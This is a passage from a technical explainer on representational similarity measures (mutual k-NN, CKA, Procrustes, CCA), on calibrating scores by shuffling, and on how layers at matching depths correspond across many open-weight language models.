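The two directions can differ. Suppose layer A groups articles by topic, and layer B groups them by topic and then by author within each topic. An article's nearest neighbour in B has the same topic, so it will be fairly near in A too. Its nearest neighbour in A may have a different author and so rank much lower in B. Δ(B→A) is then smaller than Δ(A→B), a sign that B's grouping is finer than A's. Mutual k-NN is symmetric, so it can't show this difference, and neither can the average of the two directions, which Doshi and colleagues mostly report.

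The table below summarises which changes to X or Y leave each score the same.

| Measure | What it compares | Rotation | Rescaling the table | Adding a constant vector | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN, cosine distance | Membership of neighbour lists | Same | Same | Can differ | Can differ |
| Information imbalance, ordinary distance | Rank of the nearest neighbour | Same | Same | Same | Can differ |
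| Linear CKA | All dot products after centring | Same | Same | Same | Can differ |
| RSA, ordinary distance | Order of all distances | Same | Same | Same | Can differ |
| Procrustes, centred and rescaled | Positions after the best rotation | Same | Same | Same | Can differ |
| CCA | Best-correlated weighted sums | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA | The same, within the largest components | Same | Same | Same | Same only if it keeps the same components |

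### What local and global measures miss

Mutual k-NN and information imbalance are local measures, because they depend on which inputs are close to each other. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance are global, because they use the whole arrangement of the inputs. Cases where the two kinds disagree completely are not hard to construct.

Suppose that 2,048 inputs form two groups of 1,024, very far apart, and that the groups are the same in both models but the arrangement of inputs within them is unrelated. The distance between the groups dominates CKA, so CKA is near 1. An input's ten nearest neighbours in each model are an arbitrary selection from the other 1,023 inputs in its group, so the mutual k-NN score is about 0.01. Now suppose instead that the inputs form tight clusters of eleven, with the same members in both models, but that the two models arrange the clusters in unrelated ways. Every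 input's ten nearest neighbours are the other members of its cluster in both models, so the mutual k-NN score is 1.

Random strings come fairly close to the case with clusters, since each of the 2,048 strings shares its last character with only about 22 others. If two layers both group strings by last character and agree on nothing else, a string's ten neighbours in each layer are an arbitrary ten of those 22, so the expected score is about 10/22, or 0.45. Two layers can therefore have a rather high mutual k-NN score even if they share only one very simple feature and arrange the groups completely differently.

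Global measures can miss information in directions with little variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is similar to CCA except that it weights each pair of principal components by the variance they explain. Ding and colleagues tested how much the measures miss on BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted principal components from a layer, smallest first, until the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer of a BERT trained with a different random seed was. For the last layer, CKA distance reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance reached the threshold with about 85% of the components deleted and accuracy at 70%, and a weighted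 form of CCA reached it with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

Weighted CCA failed in a different way. It put layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network, so changing the random seed mattered more than a large change in depth. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second network from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance was again in between and needed a gap of four or five layers. Weighted CCA's failure seems the more serious of the two for comparing layers at different depths, since differences between models would hide differences between depths.

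### Whether any measure is best

Finding the best similarity measure requires cases where the right answer is known. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark of such cases, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets from language, vision and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of its six tests check whether a measure gives lower similarity scores to models whose predictions differ more. Three others check whether the scores separate groups of models that were trained differently, for instance on data with artificial shortcuts that give away the right label and on data where the shortcuts are random. The last test checks whether layers further apart within a network get lower scores.

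No measure was best overall. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for vision was Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mutual k-NN but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists. Two lists of ten with seven in common score 7/13, or 0.54, instead of the 0.7 they would score under mutual k-NN.

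Even for a single language model, the ranking of the similarity measures changed from test to test. On BERT with a dataset of film reviews, Jaccard similarity scored 0.64 and CKA 0.38 at recognising models that relied on different shortcuts, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. CKA scored 0.59 and Jaccard 0.35 at recognising models trained on randomised labels. On the test of layer order, both had a correlation of 0.96. Preprocessing also affected the scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they rescale the tables scored 0.49 and 0.86 on the test with randomised labels.

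CKA's first place for language is limited evidence that it works well for comparing layers across models, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a measure can match the layers of two different language models. Apart from the test of layer order, the benchmark uses only final-layer representations, and it compares models of the same architecture after fine-tuning them for classification.

Bo and colleagues judged similarity measures by how well they matched the models' behaviour. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each of 19 vision models, some of them untrained, on 20 datasets. They then tested whether pairs of models with similar representations also made similar classifications. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity, averaged across datasets, was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for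 CCA. Linear predictivity, which measures how well one model's activations predict the other's by regression, was so flexible that trained networks could predict the activations of untrained ones.

Mutual k-NN was one of the eight measures but not one of the three that stood out, all of which are global. This seems to contradict ReSi, where neighbour overlap did well on vision models, but the two studies set different tasks. Bo and colleagues compared different architectures and included networks with random weights, which are very different from trained ones. ReSi mostly compared variants of one architecture, which differ more subtly. Procrustes distance was exceptionally good at separating trained from untrained models, which probably accounts for part of its high correlation with behaviour.

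Bo and colleagues also found that their behavioural measures correlated much more strongly with one another (0.85 on average) than the representational ones did (0.58). They caution that a good measure need not match behaviour exactly, because networks can produce the same outputs in different ways.

### Which measure for which question

Wolfram and Schein claim only that mutual k-NN shows that layers at corresponding depths share some properties, not that it is the correct measure. This is a sound argument for positive results. If one reasonable measure shows a clear pattern across layers, the models share something, even if other measures miss it. Wolfram and Schein mention earlier studies whose measures did not reveal the diagonal structure. But when the pattern disappears on random strings, this shows only that neighbour lists no longer match by depth, and another property might still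 match.

Mutual k-NN is a natural way to measure whether two layers treat the same inputs as alike, and it is easy to check by reading the lists of neighbors. Its value depends on *k* and the number of inputs, so both should stay fixed when comparing ordinary text with random strings. In the five-input example, the score is 0.8 with *k* = 1 or 2, 0.93 with *k* = 3 and necessarily 1 with *k* = 4. Information imbalance is a useful second measure because it doesn't require choosing *k*, and comparing its two directions can show whether one layer makes finer distinctions than the other.

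Linear CKA or Procrustes distance is more suitable for questions about the overall arrangement of the inputs, or about whether differences between layers are likely to affect behaviour. Procrustes is safer when smaller components may matter. With either measure, it helps to repeat the calculation without the few inputs that have the longest activation vectors, since one outlier can raise CKA almost to 1. Researchers disagree about whether global and local measures support the same conclusions about different models, partly because of the scores these measures can produce by chance.

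CCA and regression are suitable for testing whether a linear map could recover one layer's information from another layer. Both need many more inputs than dimensions, and regression should be scored on inputs not used to fit the map.

Like the neighbour score, the other measures cannot show whether two representations encode their shared information along the same directions. Doshi and colleagues test this within a single model that processes two artificial languages. They train a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations for one language, then apply it without retraining to the activations for the other. Comparing two different models this way would first require fitting a map between their activations on other inputs.

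## Telling similarity from chance and from artefacts

Two layers that have nothing in common still score above zero on most similarity measures. This chance score depends on the measure, the number of inputs and sometimes the width of the models, so a score of 0.6 can be strong evidence of shared structure or no evidence at all. Two layers can also score above chance when they agree only on some trivial property of the inputs.

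### The chance level of mutual k-NN

If layer B is unrelated to layer A, an input's *k* nearest neighbours in B amount to a random draw of *k* from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of the input's *k* nearest neighbours in A then has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being one of its neighbours in B, so the expected share of common neighbours is also k/(n − 1). Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The expected share does not depend on the width of the layers.

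With *k* = 10 and *n* = 2,048, as in Wolfram and Schein's study, the chance level is 10/2,047, or 0.0049. Two unrelated layers would share about one neighbour for every 20 inputs, whereas the ice-climbing article alone had seven shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues also derive the variance for a single input, which gives a standard deviation of 0.022. Treating the inputs as independent, which is only roughly true, gives a standard deviation of 0.022/√2,048, or about 0.0005, for the average. Even a score of 0.01 would then be ten standard deviations above chance, though the layers would share only 1% of their neighbours.

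In the five-input example, where the chance level is 0.5, there are only 120 ways to pair the inputs of model A with those of model B, few enough to try them all. Sixteen pairings give a score of 0.8 or higher, and four of these give a perfect 1. A random pairing would therefore score at least the observed 0.8 about 13% of the time, so that score is weak evidence that the two models share anything.

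### Why wide layers look alike under CKA

The chance level of linear CKA depends on width. Suppose X and Y each contain *n* independent rows of *d* independent standard normal numbers. An entry of YᵀX is a sum of *n* products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages *n*, and the *d*² entries together give ‖YᵀX‖² ≈ nd². In XᵀX, the *d* diagonal entries are each about *n*, while the squares of the others average *n*. This gives ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn² + d²n = dn(n + d), and the same holds for Y. Dividing the numerator by the denominator,

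CKA ≈ nd² / (dn(n + d)) = d/(n + d).

For a width of 4,096, the estimated chance level is 0.67 with 2,048 inputs and still 0.33 with 8,192. The formula is a rough estimate and not a published result, but it agrees with the finding of Gröger and colleagues that the chance level grows like d/n.

CKA can give unrelated layers a high score because its tables include each input's similarity to itself. Independent vectors in a wide layer are almost perpendicular, so for *n* inputs, the *n* × *n* table of dot products has large numbers on the diagonal and relatively small ones everywhere else. Two such tables look alike even if the layers compute different things.

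Width also inflates the score when the layers share a signal. Suppose half the variance of every coordinate comes from a signal shared by both models, and the other half is independent noise. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. With the shared signal added, the arithmetic above gives 0.75 for *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 2,048, compared with 0.67 when the true value is 0.

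Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. If all the variance were spread evenly over 50 directions, the chance level would be 50/2,098, or 0.02. A model's width therefore sets only a rough upper limit, and one has to measure the actual level on the activations. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, Procrustes similarity also rose with width, but RSA stayed near zero.

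One remedy is unbiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal entries. Despite its name, this version only reduces the bias, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They don't recommend any single measure, but they show that the squared distance between the two centred tables does have an unbiased estimator. Unlike CKA, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, which is inconvenient when comparing models whose activation vectors differ greatly in length.

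### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any measure. To calibrate the score of two layers:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each activation in X has the activation of some random input as its partner, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 at least 200 times. The resulting scores form the permutation null.
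4. Sort all the scores, including the original one, and take the critical value τ. For a 5% significance level and 200 shuffles, it is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
5. Rescale the original score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ)/(1 − τ)).

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the layers and keeps the arrangement of points within each layer. The shuffled scores therefore include any effect of width, outliers or uneven variance on the chance level, so the procedure does not need to assume that activations are Gaussian.

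The rescaling matters as much as the threshold. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, τ would be slightly above 0.67, so the raw 0.75 becomes (0.75 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.25. In the five-input example, where one can use all 120 pairings instead of a random sample, τ is 0.8, so the calibrated score is 0. For mutual k-NN with 2,048 inputs, τ is only about 0.006, so a raw score of 0.45 hardly changes.

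A calibrated score of 0 means only that two layers' uncalibrated score is no higher than shuffled pairs often reach, so the layers may still be related. The procedure is also fast for measures based on neighbours, because shuffling only relabels existing lists. Gröger and colleagues report about 50 milliseconds per pair of layers for 200 shuffles on an older graphics card. At that speed, all 1,344 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would take a little over a minute.

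### The best score over many layer pairs

Researchers often summarise the similarity of two models by the highest score among all pairs of layers. This maximum tends to rise with the number of pairs, even if the layers have nothing in common. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B have 1,344. Larger models usually have more layers and wider ones, and both make the models look more alike.

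Even when every pair is calibrated separately, some will pass by chance. With a 5% threshold for each of 1,344 pairs, about 67 would do so on average. These pairs would probably cluster, because adjacent layers of a model have similar activations and so tend to pass together. A cluster of high scores could then look like a meaningful pattern.

Gröger and colleagues instead calibrate the maximum score across all layer pairs. They shuffle the inputs once, apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, compute all the layer pairs and record the highest score. Repeating this gives a null distribution for the maximum. The shuffle must be the same for every layer because this preserves the similarity between adjacent layers, and therefore the number of truly separate chances to get a high score. To test the method, they built pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of independent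 random numbers. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, as did the highest score after calibrating each layer pair separately, but the rise disappeared when they calibrated the maximum.

The same reasoning applies to other summaries, such as the average over each layer's best match. A researcher has to apply every step used on the real scores, including any selection, to the shuffled scores too.

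For mutual k-NN at *n* = 2,048, the correction is small in absolute terms. If the 1,344 scores were independent, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above chance, at roughly 0.0065. Selecting the highest score therefore can't explain scores of 0.3 or 0.5, but it could explain a single layer pair that stands out slightly among scores close to zero.

### A test on the Platonic representation hypothesis

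These corrections have changed a wider debate about whether neural networks converge. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training data, objectives and even types of input approach a common statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models represented captions more similarly to how vision models represented the matching images.

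Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned images, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
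|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears after calibration, but that models still converge on which inputs are neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, and the result for unbiased CKA supports their case better than the one for linear CKA. All 204 pairs also remained significantly above chance on the global measures. The models therefore share some global structure, but there is little evidence that they share more of it as they become more capable.

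CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel is also a local measure, since only close pairs of inputs affect it, yet its calibrated scores were near zero. Gröger and colleagues infer that the models agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point. It argues that comparing CKA with mutual k-NN mixes up two differences, because CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, while mutual k-NN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours. Separating the two requires a global measure that ignores distances, so the paper computes the share of links that the minimum spanning trees of two models have in common. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length.

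On the same 204 pairs, this overlap rose with capability much as mutual k-NN did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that shrinks as the models disagree about its length. Average scores kept 83 to 86% of their original value under a tolerant setting, and 35 to 39% under a stricter one, where a 10% disagreement reduces the weight to about 0.39. You et al. acknowledge that a stricter criterion inevitably lowers the scores. But the rise with capability also flattened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on relations rather than distances, at both local and global scales.

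The claim about relations and distances seems sound, but the claim about scale is weaker. Apart from ties, the link between an input and its single nearest neighbour is always in the minimum spanning tree, and such links make up at least half of the tree. The overlap between two trees therefore largely measures local similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) tests this and finds that the tree overlap mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours. The trees also share more of their other links than expected by chance, but the number of these shared links has no established trend with model size.

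The debate supports using mutual k-NN to compare which inputs are neighbours in different layers of language models, but not how far apart those inputs are.

### How the number of inputs changes the score

The chance level of mutual k-NN falls as the number of inputs grows, but so does the score of models that share structure. Suppose two models sort texts into the same 50 equally common topics and agree on nothing else. With 1,000 texts, each text has 19 others on its topic, so two lists of ten nearest neighbours share about 10/19 of their entries, or 53%. With a million texts, each text has 19,999 others on its topic, and the score falls to about 0.05%. The models share the same information in both cases, and both scores are about 50 times the chance level.

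In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues compared images and captions in sets of 1,024 to a million. With *k* fixed, mutual k-NN collapsed in the larger sets, and it rose less with language performance. They concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the nearest 0.001% of a million, so it is harder for two models to agree on them in the larger set.

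These two positions are compatible. A low score in a large set shows that models disagree about fine distinctions, but not that their agreement in the small set was spurious. Increasing *k* in proportion to *n* keeps the comparison at roughly the same level of detail. The trend with capability is harder to explain away by set size alone. If it fades in large sets, better models may be converging mainly on coarse distinctions.

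Calibration subtracts the chance level, but scores from input sets of different sizes still aren't comparable, because the ten nearest neighbours are a smaller fraction of a larger set.

### Agreement that shuffling cannot explain away

The permutation null represents layers with no relationship. Suppose two layers group texts only by their last character. Shuffling the inputs destroys this agreement, so the shuffled scores are low and the calibrated score is high. The high score is correct evidence that the layers have something in common, but it doesn't show whether they share a surface feature or an understanding of the texts.

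Even networks that have learned nothing can have high similarity scores. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues added so much noise to an image network's weights that it became essentially random. In the first layer, two such networks had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 photographs, while the original network and a copy trained further on similar images scored only 0.95. Photographs with similar pixels produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, so the random networks scored high because they had received the same photographs.

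Their remedy is to remove the similarity of the inputs from the comparison. They compute a table K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs and a table K of similarities between their activations in a layer. They then fit K as a multiple of K⁰ and keep the remainder,

dK = K − αK⁰,

where α is the number that makes the squared entries of the remainder as small as possible in total. After a small technical adjustment to make the remainders valid similarity tables, they compute CKA between those of the two networks. This deconfounded CKA was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which restores the expected order.

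They found a similar improvement for text. They trained copies of a multilingual model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected a copy to change more if its language's data differed more from the English data. The similarity between the original model and each copy had a rank correlation with the similarity of the data of −0.36 using ordinary CKA and 0.92 using the deconfounded version. The difference is large, but they tested only four languages.

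Deconfounding works best in early layers. Later layers may depend on the inputs in more complicated ways than a single multiple of K⁰ can capture. In the deepest blocks of the image networks, neither version of CKA separated trained pairs from random ones. There is also no obvious choice of K⁰ for text. A researcher could count shared words, shared characters or matching final characters, and the correction removes only the kind of similarity that K⁰ measures.

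One can also restrict the shuffling. Gröger and colleagues recommend this when inputs come in groups, because unrestricted shuffling treats dependent inputs as interchangeable. Restricted shuffling can control for a surface feature too. To check whether the similarity between layers on random strings reflects more than the last character, one shuffles the inputs only among strings that end in the same character. If it reflects nothing else, the shuffled scores will be about as high as the original one, and the calibrated score will be close to 0. If the original score is clearly higher, the layers must share some other property.

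Shuffling inputs within groups requires groups of a reasonable size. In a set of 2,048 random strings, enough strings share their last character, but so few share their last two that most inputs would stay where they are. The shuffled scores would then be close to the original score regardless of what the layers have in common. Shuffling among strings that share their last two characters would require a far larger set, or strings generated so that the same endings recur.

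Both remedies handle only features that the researcher has thought of. Whether to remove these features depends on the research question. If the researcher wants to know whether two models represent the topics of news articles similarly, agreement about the final punctuation mark is an artefact. But in random strings, surface features are nearly all there is to encode, so removing them may remove what the researcher wants to study.

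### Untrained networks as a control

A researcher can avoid listing surface features by comparing models that have the same architectures but random weights. These models receive the same inputs through the same tokenisers but have learned nothing, so their agreement can only come from the inputs, the tokenisers and the architectures.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models on 800 problems and finds that the untrained models used as a control had a higher average CKA with one another than the trained models did, at 0.864 against 0.612. With 800 inputs and a width of 3,000, unrelated activations would score about 0.79 if they were evenly spread, so part of the gap may arise because untrained models spread their activations more evenly. But width can't explain why the untrained models also had higher neighbour overlap, at 0.592 against 0.435.

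The study concludes that much of the observed convergence is architectural rather than learned. This doesn't quite follow, because trained models may be similar in different ways from untrained ones. A random network tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so two random networks can both preserve the surface similarity of the problems. Training may replace some of this shared structure with structure based on meaning. The similarity score could then fall even though the models have learned a good deal in common, so subtracting the untrained score from the trained one makes little sense.

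Some evidence suggests that the structure shared by untrained models differs in kind from the structure shared by trained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also reports higher CKA and Procrustes similarity between the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 when the models are untrained than when they are trained, though it compares these scores for only this one pair. However, inputs with related meanings did not cluster together in the untrained models in any of 20 tests. In vision, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested untrained versions of 79 architectures. The untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far above chance, but these dimensions differed strongly from those that trained networks share.

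A more informative control compares trained models with each other, untrained models with each other, and trained models with untrained ones. If two trained layers share neighbours that no untrained layer has, training must have contributed to their agreement. Checking which inputs are neighbours in each case would show more than the average scores.

Preprocessing can affect the control too. Some studies have found that untrained image networks match activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than trained networks do. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces this to a convention in RSA. The usual correlation distance changes when units have different average responses over the inputs, and this can reverse which network appears to match the brain better. Cosine distance without centring may well cause the same problem for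 language models, so it would be sensible to run the comparison with and without centring before concluding what training adds.

### Symmetries that hide agreement

All these problems can make layers look too similar. Symmetries in the inputs can have the opposite effect, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026).

Their simplest example has four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds to directions within 90 degrees of its own, more strongly the closer they are. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, an input from any of these directions activates only the matching neuron, so the activations for the four inputs are perpendicular. If all the preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, an input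 from the north activates two neurons equally. One of these also responds to the east, so the activations for north and east now have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Both networks encode every direction perfectly, and no direction has a special role. Yet their similarity tables differ, and linear CKA on the four compass directions is only 0.82. In one network, east, south and west are all equally far from north, while in the other, east and west are nearer to north than south is. Rotating the activations can't turn one arrangement into the other, so using a measure that is invariant to rotation doesn't remove the difference.

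Random strings have many more exact symmetries than ordinary text. For example, swapping "q" and "z" throughout a random string gives one that is just as probable. In principle, two models could encode such strings equally well and still disagree about which are alike. However, the result of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth applies only to tasks that respect the symmetry. Predicting English text does not, because "q" and "z" occur in different words. How much these symmetries lower scores between real language models is unknown, but they are another reason not to treat a low score on random strings as proof that the models encode different information.

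## Comparing all layers of two models on ordinary text

A similarity score compares one layer of one model with one layer of another. To compare two whole models, researchers score every such pair and arrange the scores in a table called an affinity matrix. Each row is a layer of the first model and each column is a layer of the second, so models with *n* and *m* layers give an *n* × *m* matrix. The following matrix compares a five-layer model with a three-layer model, using invented mutual k-NN scores.

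| | Layer 1 of 3 | Layer 2 of 3 | Layer 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 of 5 | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2 of 5 | **0.4** | **0.3** | 0.1 |
| Layer 3 of 5 | **0.2** | **0.5** | **0.2** |
| Layer 4 of 5 | 0.1 | **0.4** | **0.3** |
| Layer 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.5** |

Reading along a row shows where a layer has its closest counterpart. Layer 3 of the longer model scores highest with layer 2 of the shorter one, and they are at relative depths of 0.6 and 0.67. The highest scores run from the top left to the bottom right, which is what diagonal structure means. (The bold type marks a region that matters for the statistical tests below.)

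A diagonal appears only if layers at corresponding depths agree across the models and each model's neighbour lists change with depth. If layers 1 and 5 of the longer model had the same neighbour lists, their rows would be identical. High scores everywhere in the matrix would mean that both models keep one set of neighbours from beginning to end, for example because every layer groups the texts by language. Wolfram and Schein consider each condition unremarkable on its own but the combination surprising. The neighbours can't be arbitrary if separately trained models agree on them, and since they change from layer to layer, they can't simply be obvious from the text either.

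### One article at four layers

For the article on ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven neighbouring texts, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share six. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama share none.

The invitations to follow somebody on Twitter may explain the earlier lists. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature behind the later ones, though they say there may be one. They argue that a surface feature would not explain away the result, because it would not explain why two companies' models rely on the same feature at one depth and on a different one at another.

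The layers in this example match only roughly in depth. Layer 10 of 32 is 31% of the way through the Llama model, while layer 20 of 42 is 48% of the way through the Gemma model. Layer 13 of Gemma would be the closest match to Llama's layer 10. The later layers match much better, at 94% and 95% of the way through. The neighbours also don't change completely between the early and late layers. A text about a company called UrtheCast appears in both comparisons, so it must be in at least one early list and at least one late list.

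### The pattern across 24 models

A result from one article and four layers could easily depend on a lucky choice, so the main experiment uses all 2,048 web texts and all layers of 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Nine of the models come from Meta, six from Google, and three each from Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Eight of the 24 are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions. The models form 276 pairs, of which 216 combine models from different developers.

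Wolfram and Schein computed an affinity matrix for every pair of models, using last-token activations and mutual k-NN with *k* = 10. Diagonal structure appeared across a wide range of pairs. To check how closely the layers correspond, they matched each layer of one model to its most similar layer in the other and plotted the two relative depths against each other. The points stayed fairly close to a straight line for all pairs. When they resized all the matrices into squares and averaged them, the average also had a diagonal.

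The pattern doesn't depend on the exact length *k* of the neighbour lists. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the scores change with *k*, but the diagonal remains even at *k* = 1, where the score is the share of texts whose nearest neighbour is the same in both layers. The diagonal also generally appears for other web text, such as IMDB film reviews. It disappears on random strings, so it does depend on the inputs resembling ordinary text.

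### Two tests of the diagonal

A visible pattern in 276 coloured grids still needs a test, and a test needs a definition of the diagonal that works when the models differ in length. For a matrix with *n* rows and *m* columns, where *n* is at least *m*, Wolfram and Schein define the generalised diagonal as all cells in row *i* and column *j* with

j ≤ i ≤ j + (n − m).

In a square matrix, the generalised diagonal is the ordinary diagonal. In the invented example, *n* − *m* is 2, so it consists of the nine cells in bold. Their average score is 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the other six. For every pair of real models, the average score was also higher on the generalised diagonal than off it.

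This region covers (n − m + 1)/n of the matrix, which is 3% for two models with 32 layers, 26% for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 61% for Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). For the last pair, Mistral's final layer counts as "on the diagonal" with every Llama layer from 32 to 80, although layer 32 is only 40% of the way through Llama. Both pairs of layers in the ice-climbing example lie on the edge of the region.

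The first test is a one-sided t-test of whether the difference between the two averages is larger than the scatter of the individual cells would produce by chance. Its largest p-value for any pair of models was 8 × 10⁻⁷. Wolfram and Schein report the largest value because they want to claim that every pair has a diagonal. To rule out at the 5% level that at least one pair lacks a diagonal, the test for every pair has to be significant at that level. Running many tests therefore doesn't make a false positive more likely, as it would if a single significant result were enough.

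However, the t-test assumes that the cells are independent, and they clearly aren't. The 1,344 cells for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B come from only 74 layers. All cells in a row share a layer, and adjacent layers are alike, so high scores tend to cluster. The test counts each of them as separate evidence, which makes the p-values far too small.

Wolfram and Schein address this with a block bootstrap:

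1. Take blocks of 5 × 5 cells from random places in the affinity matrix. Blocks may overlap, and a block that runs over one edge continues at the opposite edge, so every cell is equally likely to be chosen.
2. Put the blocks together into a new matrix of the original size.
3. Compute the difference between the averages on and off the generalised diagonal.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and count how often the scrambled matrices give a difference at least as large as the real one.

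The scrambled matrices keep the similarity between adjacent cells but lose the large-scale arrangement. For most pairs of models, none of the 100,000 scrambled matrices had a difference as large as the original. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.0048, or 0.0154 with blocks of 10 × 10 cells. Larger blocks preserve more of the dependence between cells, but only about 13 fit into a 42 × 32 matrix, so a random arrangement is more likely to resemble a diagonal by chance. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the difference is significant at that level for every pair.

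Scrambling the matrix keeps the same scores and tests where the high ones are, whereas shuffling the inputs shows whether two layers have anything in common.

A positive result also shows less than the word "diagonal" suggests. The cells off the generalised diagonal always form two triangles in the corners of the matrix, where early layers of one model meet late layers of the other. When the models differ in length, low scores in these corners are enough for a positive result. A matrix could well pass if all early layers agreed with each other and all late layers agreed with each other, with no finer order within either group. The evidence for a gradual progression comes from the plots of each layer's best match, which Wolfram and Schein did not test in the same way.

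### Where the correspondence stretches

Relative depth describes the correspondence less well when one model has many more layers than the other. In the matrix for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, the early layers correspond almost one to one, by layer number. Many middle layers of the Llama model correspond to a few layers of the Mistral model. The late layers are fairly similar to one another, which blurs that part of the diagonal. Wolfram and Schein call this pattern typical and estimate that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one.

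That is hard to reconcile with a strictly proportional correspondence, because layer 15 is 19% of the way through the Llama model and 47% of the way through the Mistral model. If the first 15 layers match one to one, the remaining 65 Llama layers must correspond to 17 Mistral layers, a ratio of nearly four to one, whereas strict proportion would give 2.5 to one throughout. The difference hardly matters for models with similar numbers of layers, but when the numbers are very different, relative depth is a poor guide to which early layers correspond.

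Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size have to parse their input, and so need about the same number of early layers to do it. The middle layers might do more abstract and optional work, which a smaller model can compress. Neighbour lists alone can't confirm this explanation, because they only show which layers are alike.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) provides some independent support by measuring how far each layer turns the activation vector. The first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers make small, even changes. The paper attributes part of the benefit of depth to averaging, with many similar layers reducing one another's errors. A deep model could then have dozens of middle layers that continue the same kind of step, and a shallow model could make the same overall change in fewer layers. The paper also considers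 whether deeper networks build new structure on top of what shallower ones compute. Networks of different depths should then have similar early layers at the same layer number, and the deeper network's additional layers should have no counterpart in the shallower one. The match between the early layers of the Llama and Mistral models fits this account, but the compressed middle doesn't. The paper concludes that no single account explains how language models use their depth.

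Layers correspond more proportionally under a different method. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fits linear maps from the layers of one model to those of another with a different number of layers, and finds that layers at the same relative positions correspond best. It infers that the deeper model merely spreads the same type of computation over more layers. Linear maps can undo stretching and mutual k-NN can't, so the basic correspondence doesn't seem to result only from using neighbour lists.

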